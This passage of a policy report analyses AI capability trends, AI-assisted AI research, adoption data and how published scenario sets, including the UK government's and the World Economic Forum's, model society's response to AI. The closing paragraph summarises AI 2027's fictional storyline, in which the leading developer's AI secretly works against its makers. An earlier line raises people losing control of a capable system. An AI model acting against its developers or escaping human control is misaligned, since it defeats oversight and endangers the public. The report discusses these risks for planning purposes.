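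The larger numbers are also hard to interpret. METR counts only coherent pieces of work that can't easily be split up, so a thousand one-hour problems do not make a thousand-hour task. At full-time hours, 35,000 hours is about 17 years of work for one person, and few projects that long are a single task in this sense. Planners would probably do better to read the figure as "longer than almost any task an employer would assign to one person" than as a quantity.

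### The OECD's four scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues used published research, trend data and expert interviews to write four scenarios for AI capabilities in 2030. Their evidence ends in October 2025. The scenarios leave out most of society's response, so they are unusually convenient as the rows of a grid.

| Scenario | What AI systems can do in 2030 | What they still need from people |
|---|---|---|
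| Progress stalls | Quickly do many tasks that take people hours, but not reliably | Detailed prompts, background information and checking |
| Progress slows | Do well-defined tasks that take people hours or days, including simple errands online | Clearly defined tasks and review of important decisions |
| Progress continues | Do many professional tasks on a computer that take people a month | General direction and limits |
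| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks, and pursue and revise broad goals | Collaboration where necessary; robots mostly still lag behind people |

The stall happens because existing methods reach fundamental limits and nobody finds a new one as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the slowdown, existing methods mature and researchers have already made the easy improvements.

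The OECD rates AI from 1 to 5, where 5 is human level, on nine indicators: language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition and critical thinking (which includes knowing what one does not know); knowledge, learning and memory; vision; physical manipulation; and robotic intelligence. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on every indicator. Each scenario has its own set of scores and two variants in which abilities develop unevenly or go further. In "Forgetful AI" and "Digital Only AI", for instance, progress continues but memory or physical skill lags behind.

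A ministry planning for care homes needs to know how well AI handles physical manipulation and social interaction, and it can learn little about either from a single number such as a software time horizon. Separate scores for each capability are more useful here, but a step from 2 to 3 has no fixed size, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from them.

The paper's Annex D makes the scenarios more concrete by extrapolating past trends. It starts from the seven-month doubling time for software tasks, compares it with trends for other kinds of task, and draws the four scenarios as different paths of the horizon at 80% success. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives an 80% horizon of 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. If that doubled every seven months, it would reach about 380 hours by the end of 2029, or a little over two months of work, fairly close to the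 month in "progress continues". With a doubling every four months, it would reach about six years of work. For planners who expect the faster trend, the OECD's continuation scenario is a slowdown.

The paper assigns no probabilities to its four scenarios. The experts it consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict progress, and they agreed that the evidence could not rule out any of the scenarios. That is a reason to test plans against all four, though they may not be equally likely. The range is also out of date, because capabilities kept rising in 2026 and a stall that began now would leave them above the level the OECD described.

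### Why the trend might hold

AI trends can continue without a new discovery, as long as developers keep doing what has worked. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that computing power could keep growing at its present rate until 2030, which would allow training runs with 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4. Electricity supply would begin to limit growth around then.

Results from 2026 fit a steady trend. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the share of research tasks the company's AI agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the same figures, adds that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year on the company's version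 of Epoch AI's index since August 2025. Epoch AI's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. According to Naam, five points have corresponded to about one doubling of the 80% horizon, so these rates imply doubling times of 3.7 and 4.3 months.

In November, the mathematician Levent Alpoge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A single proof doesn't establish a trend, but it is strong evidence that AI had not reached its limit in mathematics.

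None of this can rule out a stall, because the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential. METR has not fitted an S-shaped curve to its data because the data show no sign of a bend, so tiny differences in them would put the plateau at very different heights.

### AI research done by AI

Acceleration requires something to shorten the doubling time, and the obvious candidate is AI that helps to build better AI. The most important evidence comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They found that since October 2025 its models had gained points on its version of Epoch AI's index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

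METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it, but METR doubted that they could explain why it lasted. As Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If the pace has doubled, this estimate implies that without AI's help Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before.

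Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind it, arguing that the data were proprietary and could help competitors. Naam gives two other possible explanations for the acceleration. Anthropic may have been partly catching up with its rivals, and the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Someone who counts only public models could also see a single jump when Anthropic released Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that reading, but few outsiders can test those models.

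Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Why, then, has progress only doubled? They may be overestimating. Hobbs and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers by about 20% while the developers believed they were working faster. But the estimate could also be right for only part of the work. If AI speeds up a share s of the work 12-fold and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

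1 / ((1 − s) + s/12)

which equals 2 when s is about 55%. On those assumptions, even infinitely fast AI would raise the speed-up only to 2.2, because the other 45% of the work would take as long as ever. Further acceleration would have to come from AI taking over some of that 45%. Whether it can is the main point in dispute. METR saw no significant bottlenecks, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

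OpenAI's data suggest what the remaining work might be. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks in writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists research judgment and planning experiments among the agents' weaknesses. OpenAI's researchers credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, though one pretraining specialist said an agent had suggested important ones.

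In a more direct test, METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up a small language model's training, which volunteers had already made 33 times faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two managed gains of only about 1% and 1.5%, while people spend roughly $2,500 on each 1% gain. But the models dated from the first half of 2026, and the volunteers had already found the easy improvements.

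Planners should also distinguish a faster trend from one that keeps getting faster. If AI doubles the pace of progress once, a seven-month doubling time becomes three and a half months and stays there. If each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, the doubling time keeps shrinking. Suppose that it starts at seven months and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. A 12-hour horizon would then reach about 13,700 hours at the end of 2029, instead of 1,140. If it starts at four months, the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

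4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / 0.1 = 40 months

so the formula predicts an infinite horizon before the end of 2029. Nothing real does that. At some point computing power, experiments or something else would limit progress, and the formula contains no information about when.

### What could stop progress

The most predictable limits are physical and financial. Hobbs and colleagues report that the cost of computing power for training a leading model grew by a factor of 2.8 a year from 2015 to 2024, and the electrical power used by a factor of 2.3 a year from 2011 to 2025. Four more years at those rates would multiply the power by about 28 and the cost by about 61, so a training run that costs $1 billion today would be followed by one that costs about $61 billion. Trade restrictions can also cut some developers off from supplies of chips. In many places data centres need water for cooling, though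 some new designs avoid using fresh water.

The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* observes that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres in the hope that METR's curve will keep rising. The trend therefore depends partly on investors' belief that it will continue. If a few expensive models disappointed investors, developers would have less money for the next ones, and a temporary slowdown could turn into a long one.

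Developers recently made progress by rapidly increasing the share of their computing power used to train models to reason with reinforcement learning. That increase cannot be repeated, because the share started small and cannot exceed 100%. Hobbs and colleagues therefore expected growth in reinforcement learning to slow by 2026, after which it can grow only as fast as total computing power. OpenAI's gains over the year show no obvious sign of this slowdown.

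The most serious argument for a stall is that progress may not transfer to work that is hard to check. Reinforcement learning is easiest where software can verify the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming. Developers can also produce their own training data there by having a model generate solutions and discarding the wrong ones. This is much harder for tasks such as choosing a research topic or managing a client. Hobbs and colleagues note that gains in reasoning seem to generalise less well than gains from pretraining.

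METR's November update supports this. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and no model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Naam makes the same argument with data from inside the laboratories, estimating that AI's horizon on real work at 80% success is about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long. OpenAI's 16 minutes can be reconciled with its 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks. If the 50% horizon is roughly two or three hours and the 80% horizon is 16 minutes, β in METR's formula is well below 1. That means agents fail at many short tasks and succeed at many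 long ones, so length is a poor guide to difficulty in real work.

Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts had predicted. But four months is a short period, and OpenAI warns that its researchers may have given agents different tasks as the agents improved. If people give better agents harder work, the measured success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability. This is good evidence that AI will stay weaker at judgment than at coding for some time. It does not show that progress in judgment has stopped, and METR's staff would give the same score to a model that fell just short of being useful this year as to one that was nowhere near.

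### Stalls, slowdowns and pauses

In a stall, developers keep trying to improve their best systems and fail. In a slowdown, they succeed but each doubling takes longer. In a pause, they choose to stop, or a government makes them. All three could look the same on a chart for a year, but they lead to different futures. Developers can resume after a pause, and may even progress faster than before for a while if chips and ideas have accumulated in the meantime, whereas nobody can end a stall just by deciding to. Policy and public opposition can also cause slowdowns, which last as long as the restrictions do, regardless of what the technology can do.

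A chart of public models can also suggest a stall while capabilities inside AI companies are still rising. OpenAI abandoned its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to Live Science, and Anthropic trained three models between July and October that it had not released when METR reported on them.

Planners should therefore look at what developers are doing as well as at the scores. Heavy spending with flat results, both in public and inside the companies, suggests a stall, while flat results after an announced halt in training suggest a pause. A few months of flat scores mean little in either case. METR says that its choice of tasks often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in both directions, and at a seven-month doubling time a factor of two is seven months of progress. (Some of that error affects every model alike, so comparisons between models are somewhat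 safer.)

AI could keep spreading even after a true stall at the frontier, as in the stall row of the office-work grid, and the OECD's stall scenario assumes that it would. Suppose AI can already do 30% of the tasks in an office but the firm gives it only 5%. Its use there could grow sixfold without any improvement in the technology. The firm would still have to connect the system to its records, decide who is responsible for mistakes and persuade its staff, which can take years.

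Existing abilities could also take much less computing power to reproduce. If better methods kept halving the amount needed for a given level of performance every eight months, training a model as good as today's would take one sixty-fourth as much after four years. Many more organisations could then train one, including some that the original developers would refuse to serve. Use can also grow very quickly once people find a system worthwhile. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September.

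## What counts as a societal response, and how much it can decide

Society's response to AI includes adaptation and governance as well as adoption. A company adopts AI when it buys a system for its call centre, and adapts when it retrains its staff to handle the complaints that the system can't settle. A law that gives callers the right to speak to a person is an example of governance.

Adoption is how widely people use AI and how much autonomy they give it. Adaptation covers changes in work, education, security and public services that alter how AI use affects people. Governance covers the laws, standards, agreements and voluntary limits that steer how people build or use AI.

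| Part | Who acts | Usual speed | What could measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Workers, firms, public bodies, criminals | Days for one person, years for a firm's core work | Share of firms, workers or working hours that use AI; share of tasks it does unsupervised |
| Adaptation | Employers, schools, hospitals, security teams, people changing jobs | Months for a training course, decades for a school system | Staff trained; time laid-off workers take to find a job; time taken to fix a security flaw |
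| Governance | Legislatures, regulators, courts, standards bodies, AI developers | Days for a developer's own limit, years for a law | Dates when rules take effect; inspections and penalties; how many firms comply |

Workers often start using AI before their employers have made any decision about it. In the survey reported in MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*, which covered small US businesses, 19% of workers said that employees trying out tools had mostly driven adoption, while 11% credited direction from the organisation. Autonomy and adaptation lagged behind use. Only 6% of the workers who used AI had it run workflows with minimal human involvement, and only about one in ten workers said they had been offered formal training.

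Time out of work measures adaptation more directly than training does. Infobae's *Los despedidos de trabajos expuestos a la IA tardan un mes más* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs study of more than 15,000 people laid off between 2016 and 2025. Those who had recently lost AI-exposed jobs took about a month longer than the others to find work, and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be jobless a year later. If adaptation improved, that gap should shrink. But Goldman inferred AI's role in these job losses from people's occupation, their industry's use of AI and whether the employer had abolished the post, without asking the people themselves. A slump in office hiring for some other reason could therefore also widen the gap.

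Governance responses vary the most in speed. OpenAI could pause its own training in September simply by deciding to, whereas the EU's AI Act took more than three years to pass, according to CFG's *The closing window for AI governance*.

A hypothetical example about cyberattacks shows how the three parts can work against each other. Suppose criminals make 1,000 serious attempts a month to break into a country's hospitals and 2% succeed, which is 20 break-ins. The criminals adopt AI agents and make 4,000 attempts, which at the same success rate would mean 80 break-ins. But the hospitals adapt by using AI to find and fix flaws in days instead of weeks, so the success rate falls to 0.4% and there are only 16 break-ins. Then the government orders AI developers to block every request that involves hacking. Most criminals switch to models they can download and run themselves, so attempts fall only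 to 3,600. But the order also takes away the best tool the hospitals' security teams had, so the success rate climbs to 1% and break-ins rise to 36.

With an exemption for security teams, the same rule would have reduced break-ins to about 14. Adoption also both helped and harmed, because the hospitals used AI to defend themselves. A scenario that describes society's response only as "strong" or "weak" can't represent these effects.

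### Adoption in late 2026

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a national sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 25.0% said yes in the latest survey, with computing and publishing firms above 60%. The share of businesses that expect to be using AI within six months is 28.2%. That may be an underestimate, since the current figure is 2.3 points higher than businesses predicted six months ago.

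Figures from before November 2025 are not comparable with later ones because the Census Bureau changed its question. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that the Bureau used to ask about AI in producing goods or services, and now asks about any business function. The share was 10% in September 2025, before the change, and 17.3% in November, after it, according to Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organisation. On the new question, use has risen by 7.7 points in about a year.

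Short dips in these figures are poor evidence of a plateau. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* used answers to the older question, released in November 2025, to estimate that the share of Americans using AI at work had fallen one percentage point to 11%. But business use rose through the following year.

AI use is wider among employees, but often occasional. The polling company Gallup found that 52% used AI at work in May 2026, up from 21% in 2023 (reported in Actualno, *Парадоксът на 2026*, 2026). When Gallup surveyed 21,648 employees in August, 32% used it at least a few times a week and 16% every day (reported in Exame, *Quanto do seu dia já passa por IA?*, 2026). Frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing, but most report no change in collaboration or mental effort (Kemp, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, 2026).

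Exame also cites a much lower figure for working hours. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimates that 5.3% of US working hours involved generative AI in the third quarter, down from 6.3% in the second. That is about two hours in a 40-hour week, averaged over all workers, including those who never use it.

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three survey estimates from late 2025: about 18% of firms had adopted AI, 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, and 78% of the workforce was at firms that had adopted AI. Allen thinks the estimates differ mainly because the surveys count different things. Firms with at least 250 employees make up only 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of the workers, and they use AI the most.

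Weighting by employment explains less than a quarter of the gap between 18% and 78%, though. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), weighting the Census Bureau's own answers this way raised the share only from 18% to 32%. The rest of the gap probably has more to do with who answers and what they count as use. The 78% comes from a survey of senior leaders, who, as Allen notes, may feel pressure to say that their firms use AI.

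Profits have changed less than the use of AI. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people at companies and other organisations in May and June for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI, and 80% said it had made them personally more productive. But only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same share as a year earlier. That figure counts any effect, however small, so the effect could have grown at organisations that already had one. However, the share who attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and called its impact significant was also flat, at about 6%. This group's organisations were more likely to have redesigned their work around AI instead of adding it to existing routines.

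A similar gap appears in how many tasks people use AI for. Richter (2026), in *AI May Not Cause Total Jobs Armageddon Afterall*, summarises Google's study of how people use its AI services. People used the services in 68% of occupations, but in the median occupation among those, they used them for only 21% of tasks. Google can't see work done with other companies' systems, so the true share may be higher.

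### Electric motors and the case for slow change

Electricity took decades to spread through American factories. Goldschlag cites estimates that electric motors took 45 years from their first use in a factory to reach 78% of capacity, and that electricity's share of manufacturing horsepower rose from 9% in 1909 to 53% in 1929.

The effect on productivity was delayed as well. In a factory run on steam, one engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them. Many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and left everything else in place. According to Actualno's summary of his argument, the economist Paul David found that productivity benefited only in the 1920s, about four decades after electrification began. By then owners were designing factories around electric power and arranging machines in the order of the work.

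The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to follow this kind of pattern. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate the invention of AI methods, the development of products, the decision to adopt them, and their spread through the economy. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so faster progress in methods doesn't speed up the economy until people have built useful products and reorganised their work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest effects to take decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They present these expectations as their median outcome, without probabilities, and say that they are setting out a worldview more than defending a proposition.

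By November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor's position had become more urgent. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call for dramatic changes to institutions. The 2025 essay rejected the idea of a sudden takeoff in AI's abilities, but they now plan to test regularly whether AI can automate AI research. They still think human and organisational change will limit the pace more than capabilities will.

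Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. They criticise people who ignore that delay, and also people who point it out and go no further. They ask whether trials could be faster, for instance by testing some effects in computer simulations. In their view, the delays are real but partly a matter of choice, so the societal response has a great deal of influence over what AI does and when.

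### Why institutions might not set the pace

Unlike an electric motor, a sufficiently capable AI system might redesign the workplace around itself. Much of the delay in adopting a technology comes from connecting it to existing records, rewriting procedures, testing the results and training staff. Most of this work is done on a computer, and AI systems are getting better at such work. A firm that let AI do it could reorganise far sooner than one that waited for consultants, and its competitors would have to follow or lose customers.

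Several heads of AI companies appear to expect something like this. Kapoor and colleagues, who oppose the view, cite Amodei's prediction of a century's progress in a few years and describe the underlying idea as superintelligence obliterating the bottlenecks. A defender doesn't have to go that far. If AI removed most of the delays in business, the economy could change within a few years even if courts and legislatures worked no faster.

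CFG's main worry is similar. Its researchers argue that AI that speeds up its own development could compress years of progress into months, so rules could become obsolete within months of taking effect. CFG adds that even 2025's AI systems, without further breakthroughs, could greatly change labour markets and democratic institutions, while most policy assumes there is time to adapt gradually. It also suspects that meaningful international cooperation may become possible only after serious incidents.

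In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens also rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view and calls for urgent work on governance and on making AI pursue the goals people intend. Part of the objection is that their 2025 essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but the reason for the essay's popularity has no bearing on whether AI will spread slowly.

If AI speeds up every institution equally, society might keep up even with very fast progress in capabilities. If it speeds up adoption but not governance, people will hand important work to AI before anyone has decided who is responsible for mistakes. The second outcome seems more likely, because firms gain customers by moving faster, while legislatures have to hear from people who disagree.

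### Is past diffusion a guide?

Earlier technologies spread at very different speeds, so anyone who predicts that AI will spread like them has to specify which ones. The first industrial robot went into service in 1961, and 60 years later only 12% of US manufacturing establishments used robots, according to Goldschlag. The share of employed adults using a computer at work took 13 years to rise from 25% to 50%. But the share of adults using social media rose from 5% to over 40% in five years.

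So far AI has spread through workplaces more like social media than like robots. Gallup's measure of AI use at work rose by 31 percentage points in about three years, while computer use at work rose by 25 points in 13 years. AI is easier to install because most offices already have computers, and Gallup counts people who use it only occasionally.

The electric motor is still a relevant precedent, because the long delay came from redesigning work after the motors were available. To see whether that is happening again, planners should watch profits and the share of working hours that involve generative AI more closely than the number of users. The precedent would look wrong if that share reached 30% by 2029 and most firms saw a clear effect on profit, and right if it stayed near 5% while models kept improving. New companies are another test, because a firm founded around AI has no old routines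 to redesign. If such firms quickly took over their markets, the economy could change before established firms reorganised.

### Can AI do the work of adopting AI?

Tinkoff and colleagues report that 32% of respondents to McKinsey's survey said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product because it could build its own with AI coding agents. But the flat profit figures suggest that software is not the only obstacle. About 20% of respondents said that operating costs had constrained their organisation's use of AI.

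Suppose a hospital needs 24 months to bring a new AI system into routine use: 16 for technical work and training, and eight for approvals by its managers, insurers and regulators. If AI makes the technical work and training ten times as fast, the total falls to 1.6 + 8 = 9.6 months. Any further gain would have to come almost entirely from faster approvals. AI might shorten these too by producing better evidence of safety, but someone would still have to accept the evidence and take responsibility.

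Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI is ready for the less structured parts of such work. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where software can check the result and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents produce research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. This is only indirect evidence about reorganising a hospital. That task is also open-ended, but many hospitals need roughly the same reorganisation, while a research paper has to contain something new.

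Better evidence would come from measuring how long many similar organisations take to go from buying an AI system to using it routinely, and recording time spent on work separately from time spent waiting for permission. If both times fell with each new generation of models, the bottlenecks would be weakening. If only the working time fell, institutions would increasingly determine the speed of adoption. In medicine, the equivalent test is whether regulators begin to accept simulations in place of parts of a clinical trial.

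### Can a late response still work?

The AI Act took roughly three years. In that time, the task time horizon would grow about 35-fold if it doubled every seven months, and 512-fold if it doubled every four. A law that legislators designed for the systems they knew at the start could easily be unsuited to the systems that exist by the end.

Acting early is also risky. CFG warns that the EU's efforts may be premature and could tie its institutions to rules that don't fit how AI develops. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI turned out to be a normal technology, drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse by adding to problems such as inequality. Both sides therefore want more resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, which is useful even when nobody knows exactly what is coming.

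Views differ on how much of the response can wait, and the answer depends on the harm. Income support still helps if a government starts paying it after people lose their jobs, but it can't give them back the years of experience they missed. Infobae reports Goldman research finding that workers displaced by earlier waves of technology had slower real wage growth afterwards. After a cyberattack, a hospital can restore its computers from backups but can't make stolen medical records secret again. And if people lost control of a highly capable system, they might not be able to respond later at all. That possibility is the strongest reason to slow development itself, as several heads of AI companies now propose.

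Governments could test whether societal responses come soon enough by recording, for each serious harm involving AI, when the first warning came, when a response took effect and how much of the damage people later repaired. A two-year delay is tolerable if the damage in the meantime is small and mostly reversible. If the damage done during such delays grew with each generation of models, responses would be coming too late, even if each one eventually worked.

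## How published AI scenarios treat the response

Few published scenario sets vary society's response as cleanly as the office-work grid did. The UK government spreads the response over several axes, while the World Economic Forum puts it on one. AI 2027 and the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG) each follow a single story that branches only near the end. The Foresight Institute starts from the response it hopes for, and the OECD mostly leaves the response out.

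### The UK government's six axes

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, offers every UK department the same five futures to test its plans against. It scores each future from 1 to 5 on six critical uncertainties.

| Uncertainty, and what a 5 means | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
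| Capability: AI beats experts at nearly all cognitive tasks | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Distribution and model access: many developers lead, and anyone can afford the best systems | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Security: AI acts as intended, and misuse is rarer and milder | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption: AI is embedded everywhere and has great autonomy | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Labour displacement: AI mainly replaces workers | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
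| Global cooperation: countries agree on shared standards | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The capability scores form three trajectories. Progress slows in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, continues in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and accelerates rapidly in Take-Off. Even at a capability score of 1, the systems of 2030 are much better than those of 2026, and at an adoption score of 1, people use AI widely but often limit what it can do alone.

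Only some of the six uncertainties describe a societal response. Adoption clearly does, and global cooperation is a form of governance. Labour displacement is closer to an outcome, since it depends on what AI can do and how firms use it. The previous set included it in adoption, but this set separates the two so that readers do not confuse how widely people use AI with how it affects jobs. Security is only partly a response, since a low score could mean either that researchers failed to find a way to control AI or that developers had one and neglected to use it.

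The method dates from that previous set, which the Government Office for Science developed in 2023 with more than 70 experts. The team started with five uncertainties, each with two extremes, which gave 32 combinations. They checked each extreme against every other and removed the combinations that made no sense, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. For 2026, the team kept broadly the same uncertainties, rewrote all the stories and added Augmented Growth to balance risks with opportunities.

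Voting for diversity is a good way to find futures that stretch people's thinking, but it tends to eliminate close neighbours, such as two scenarios that differ in only one respect. Such pairs make the fairest comparison but look redundant to voters. Six five-point scales allow 15,625 combinations, and no two of the five published scenarios are close neighbours.

### Same capability, boom or slump

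Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy come closest to a fair comparison because their AI systems are almost identical. In both, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, including tasks that would take an experienced person a month or longer.

In Augmented Growth, most firms use AI to produce more instead of cutting staff. People direct teams of AI agents and check their work, unemployment stays stable, and real wages grow as fast as they did in the 2000s. In Transformation Economy, firms automate whole jobs, and only half of the people who lose them find new ones. Unemployment reaches recession levels, and the fall in spending cancels out almost all the growth expected from AI.

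Comparing Augmented Growth with Transformation Economy doesn't show a minister how to get the boom and avoid the slump, because the other five scores all differ too. Several US companies lead in Augmented Growth, while in Transformation Economy two dominate and much of the profit leaves the UK. Allies agree on safety standards only in Augmented Growth.

The cost of running AI also differs between the scenarios. In Augmented Growth, a shortage of computing power slows automation and gives the labour market time to adapt. Computing power also limits automation somewhat in Transformation Economy, but better methods and more supply have made an AI worker far cheaper than a human one. After reading both scenarios, a minister might propose a law to keep people in charge of important decisions. Such a law might save jobs, but the jobs in Augmented Growth may have survived mainly because computing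 power was scarce.

The two slowdown scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, have a similar problem. Their AI is almost the same, but in Open Frontier cheap models that anyone can download have nearly caught up with the best. Firms in that scenario adopt AI more deeply and lay off many junior staff, and criminals use it for frequent attacks. Readers learn that a slowdown in AI wouldn't by itself protect jobs or computer networks, but they can't tell how much of the difference comes from open models and how much from the story's conflict in East Asia.

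### Why the UK government is missing

The Government Office for Science left all UK government intervention out of its scenarios so that departments could use them to test policies. If the Transformation Economy scenario already included a national retraining scheme, officials who tested their own scheme against it would count some of the benefits twice. Climate researchers left climate policy out of their socioeconomic pathways for much the same reason.

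None of the five scenarios is a realistic picture of Britain in 2030. In Transformation Economy, for example, unemployment starts to climb steeply in 2029, and any real government would presumably respond within the year. Readers should treat the scenario as the starting point for a test and add the government's response themselves.

The rule is also hard to follow consistently. In Augmented Growth, the EU and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the UK, agree on shared safety standards. AI also makes public healthcare much better for British patients, which would be unlikely unless the government decided to buy it. A department that tested a proposed safety treaty against this scenario would be testing it in a world that already had something similar.

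### The missing future of capable AI and slow adoption

The scenarios generally assume that more capable AI brings more adoption, because reliable systems have more uses and people trust them more. The writers acknowledge that laws, culture or organisations' habits could hold adoption back even as AI improves, and their glossary says the axes should be independent. But adoption scores 1 or 3 in the scenarios where progress slows, and 4 or 5 in all the others. Slow Burn is the only scenario in which firms take up AI as slowly as they once took up electricity, and it is also the one with the least capable AI.

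The set of scenarios therefore has no future in which AI can do a month's work on its own but most firms don't let it. Kapoor and Narayanan expect a future close to the missing one.

A planner can fill this gap by combining a capability score of 3 with an adoption score of 1. Suppose the Treasury is counting on AI to raise productivity, and with it tax revenue, by 2030. In the published scenarios, AI has little effect on productivity only when its progress has slowed, so officials might watch AI's test scores for signs of trouble. In the added scenario, those test scores would keep rising but the revenue wouldn't come, so officials would do better to watch how much work firms are handing over to AI.

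Departments can create new gaps when they adapt the scenarios. The Department of Health and Social Care assumed AI would become highly capable, because it thought the important question was how the health system would use it. It worked with Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and left out both slowdown scenarios. This focuses the exercise on what the department can influence, but omits what would happen to hospitals that reorganised around AI systems that never became reliable enough.

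### One axis for the whole response

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) is intended mainly for businesses and has a much simpler design. Its two axes are AI advancement, which is either exponential or incremental, and workforce readiness, meaning how many workers have the skills they need in an economy shaped by AI.

| | Widespread readiness | Limited readiness |
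|---|---|---|
| **Exponential advancement** | **Supercharged Progress.** Many occupations disappear, but new ones grow quickly and many workers move into them. | **The Age of Displacement.** Technology does more than half of all tasks, and unemployment soars. |
| **Incremental advancement** | **Co-Pilot Economy.** People work alongside AI, and productivity rises steadily. | **Stalled Progress.** A few firms and regions gain, while many displaced workers move into worse jobs. |

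Each of the four cells has a scenario, so planners can compare them along either axis. In Supercharged Progress, for instance, a well-prepared workforce keeps unemployment down despite exponential progress in AI, but wages still fall sharply in most sectors. This would help a trade union decide whether to bargain for training or for a share of profits, since its members would probably need both if AI advances quickly.

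Workforce readiness is only one part of how people respond to AI, and other parts of the response also vary between the scenarios. In Supercharged Progress, some governments try out a universal basic income, and competition from open models keeps AI agents cheap. In The Age of Displacement, some governments tax AI instead, and a handful of companies as powerful as states set the price of automation. Workforce readiness therefore explains only part of the difference between the two stories.

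Both axes are also hard to measure. The World Economic Forum notes that no standard global measure of AI skills exists. It measures capability with a benchmark on which the top five models already averaged 84.2%, so even exponential progress could raise that average by less than 16 points.

The Forum draws nine strategies from the scenarios and calls them "no-regret" because they should help businesses prepare for any of the four futures. One is to invest in collaboration between people and AI. This suits the Co-Pilot Economy very well. In The Age of Displacement, however, opportunities for people to complement AI are shrinking by 2030, and a company that had spent years designing work for teams of people and AI might well regret it. The investment could still pay for itself before then, but the company would need to work that out for each future.

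### A single story with a late fork

AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a detailed storyline that splits into two endings. In October 2027, a leaked memo reveals evidence that the most advanced AI at OpenBrain, the fictional leading US developer, is working against its makers. A small committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

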